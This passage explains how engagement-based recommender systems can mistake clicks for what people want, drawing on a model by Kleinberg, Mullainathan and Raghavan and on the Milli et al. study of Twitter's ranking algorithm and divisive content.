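Social media companies face this problem when they infer what people want from what they click on and how long they stay. A headline such as "You won't believe what happened next" attracts clicks by making people curious, whether or not the article is worth reading. A program that takes every click as a sign of what people want will show them more clickbait, and the clicks that follow will seem to confirm that they want it. The program relies on the same assumption as the "greedy" account of the dieter who eats cake in the evening.

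The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model a person who uses such a service. An impulsive part of her decides whether to keep scrolling, and a more reflective part decides whether to open the app. They assume that the company sincerely wants to make her better off but sees only how much she uses the app. The table gives an invented example, which subtracts 1 unit for each minute she spends on the app because she could have done something else with that time.

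| What the app shows her | Minutes a day | Value of what she sees | Value minus the cost of her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of articles | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| More clickbait | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Better articles | 40 | 70 | 30 |

Suppose that adding clickbait to an app and improving its articles would each double the time a user spends on it. The company then can't tell from her minutes which change helped her. If it adds clickbait, her use may keep rising, which would look excellent in the company's data, until the reflective part of her decides that the app is no longer worth opening and she deletes it.

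In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and co-authors tested whether the posts Twitter users respond to are the ones they say they want. They compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose, largely by predicting what users would respond to, with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed. The algorithm showed users more political posts that expressed anger and more hostility towards the other side. Users said they did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but may also have shown them more posts that agreed with their existing views.

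This is good evidence that the algorithm was not giving people what they would ask for, but people do not always ask for what is best for them. Someone may tell a researcher that she wants calm and balanced political news because it is the respectable answer. The evidence that she wants it would be stronger if she also gave something up for it, as participants in the study of smartphone use did by limiting their apps.

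A company could build on this by letting people choose on Sunday what their feed will show for the rest of the week. Many would probably choose less clickbait and be glad of it. But on Monday evening some would want the clickbait back, and the company would have to decide whether to let them change the setting.
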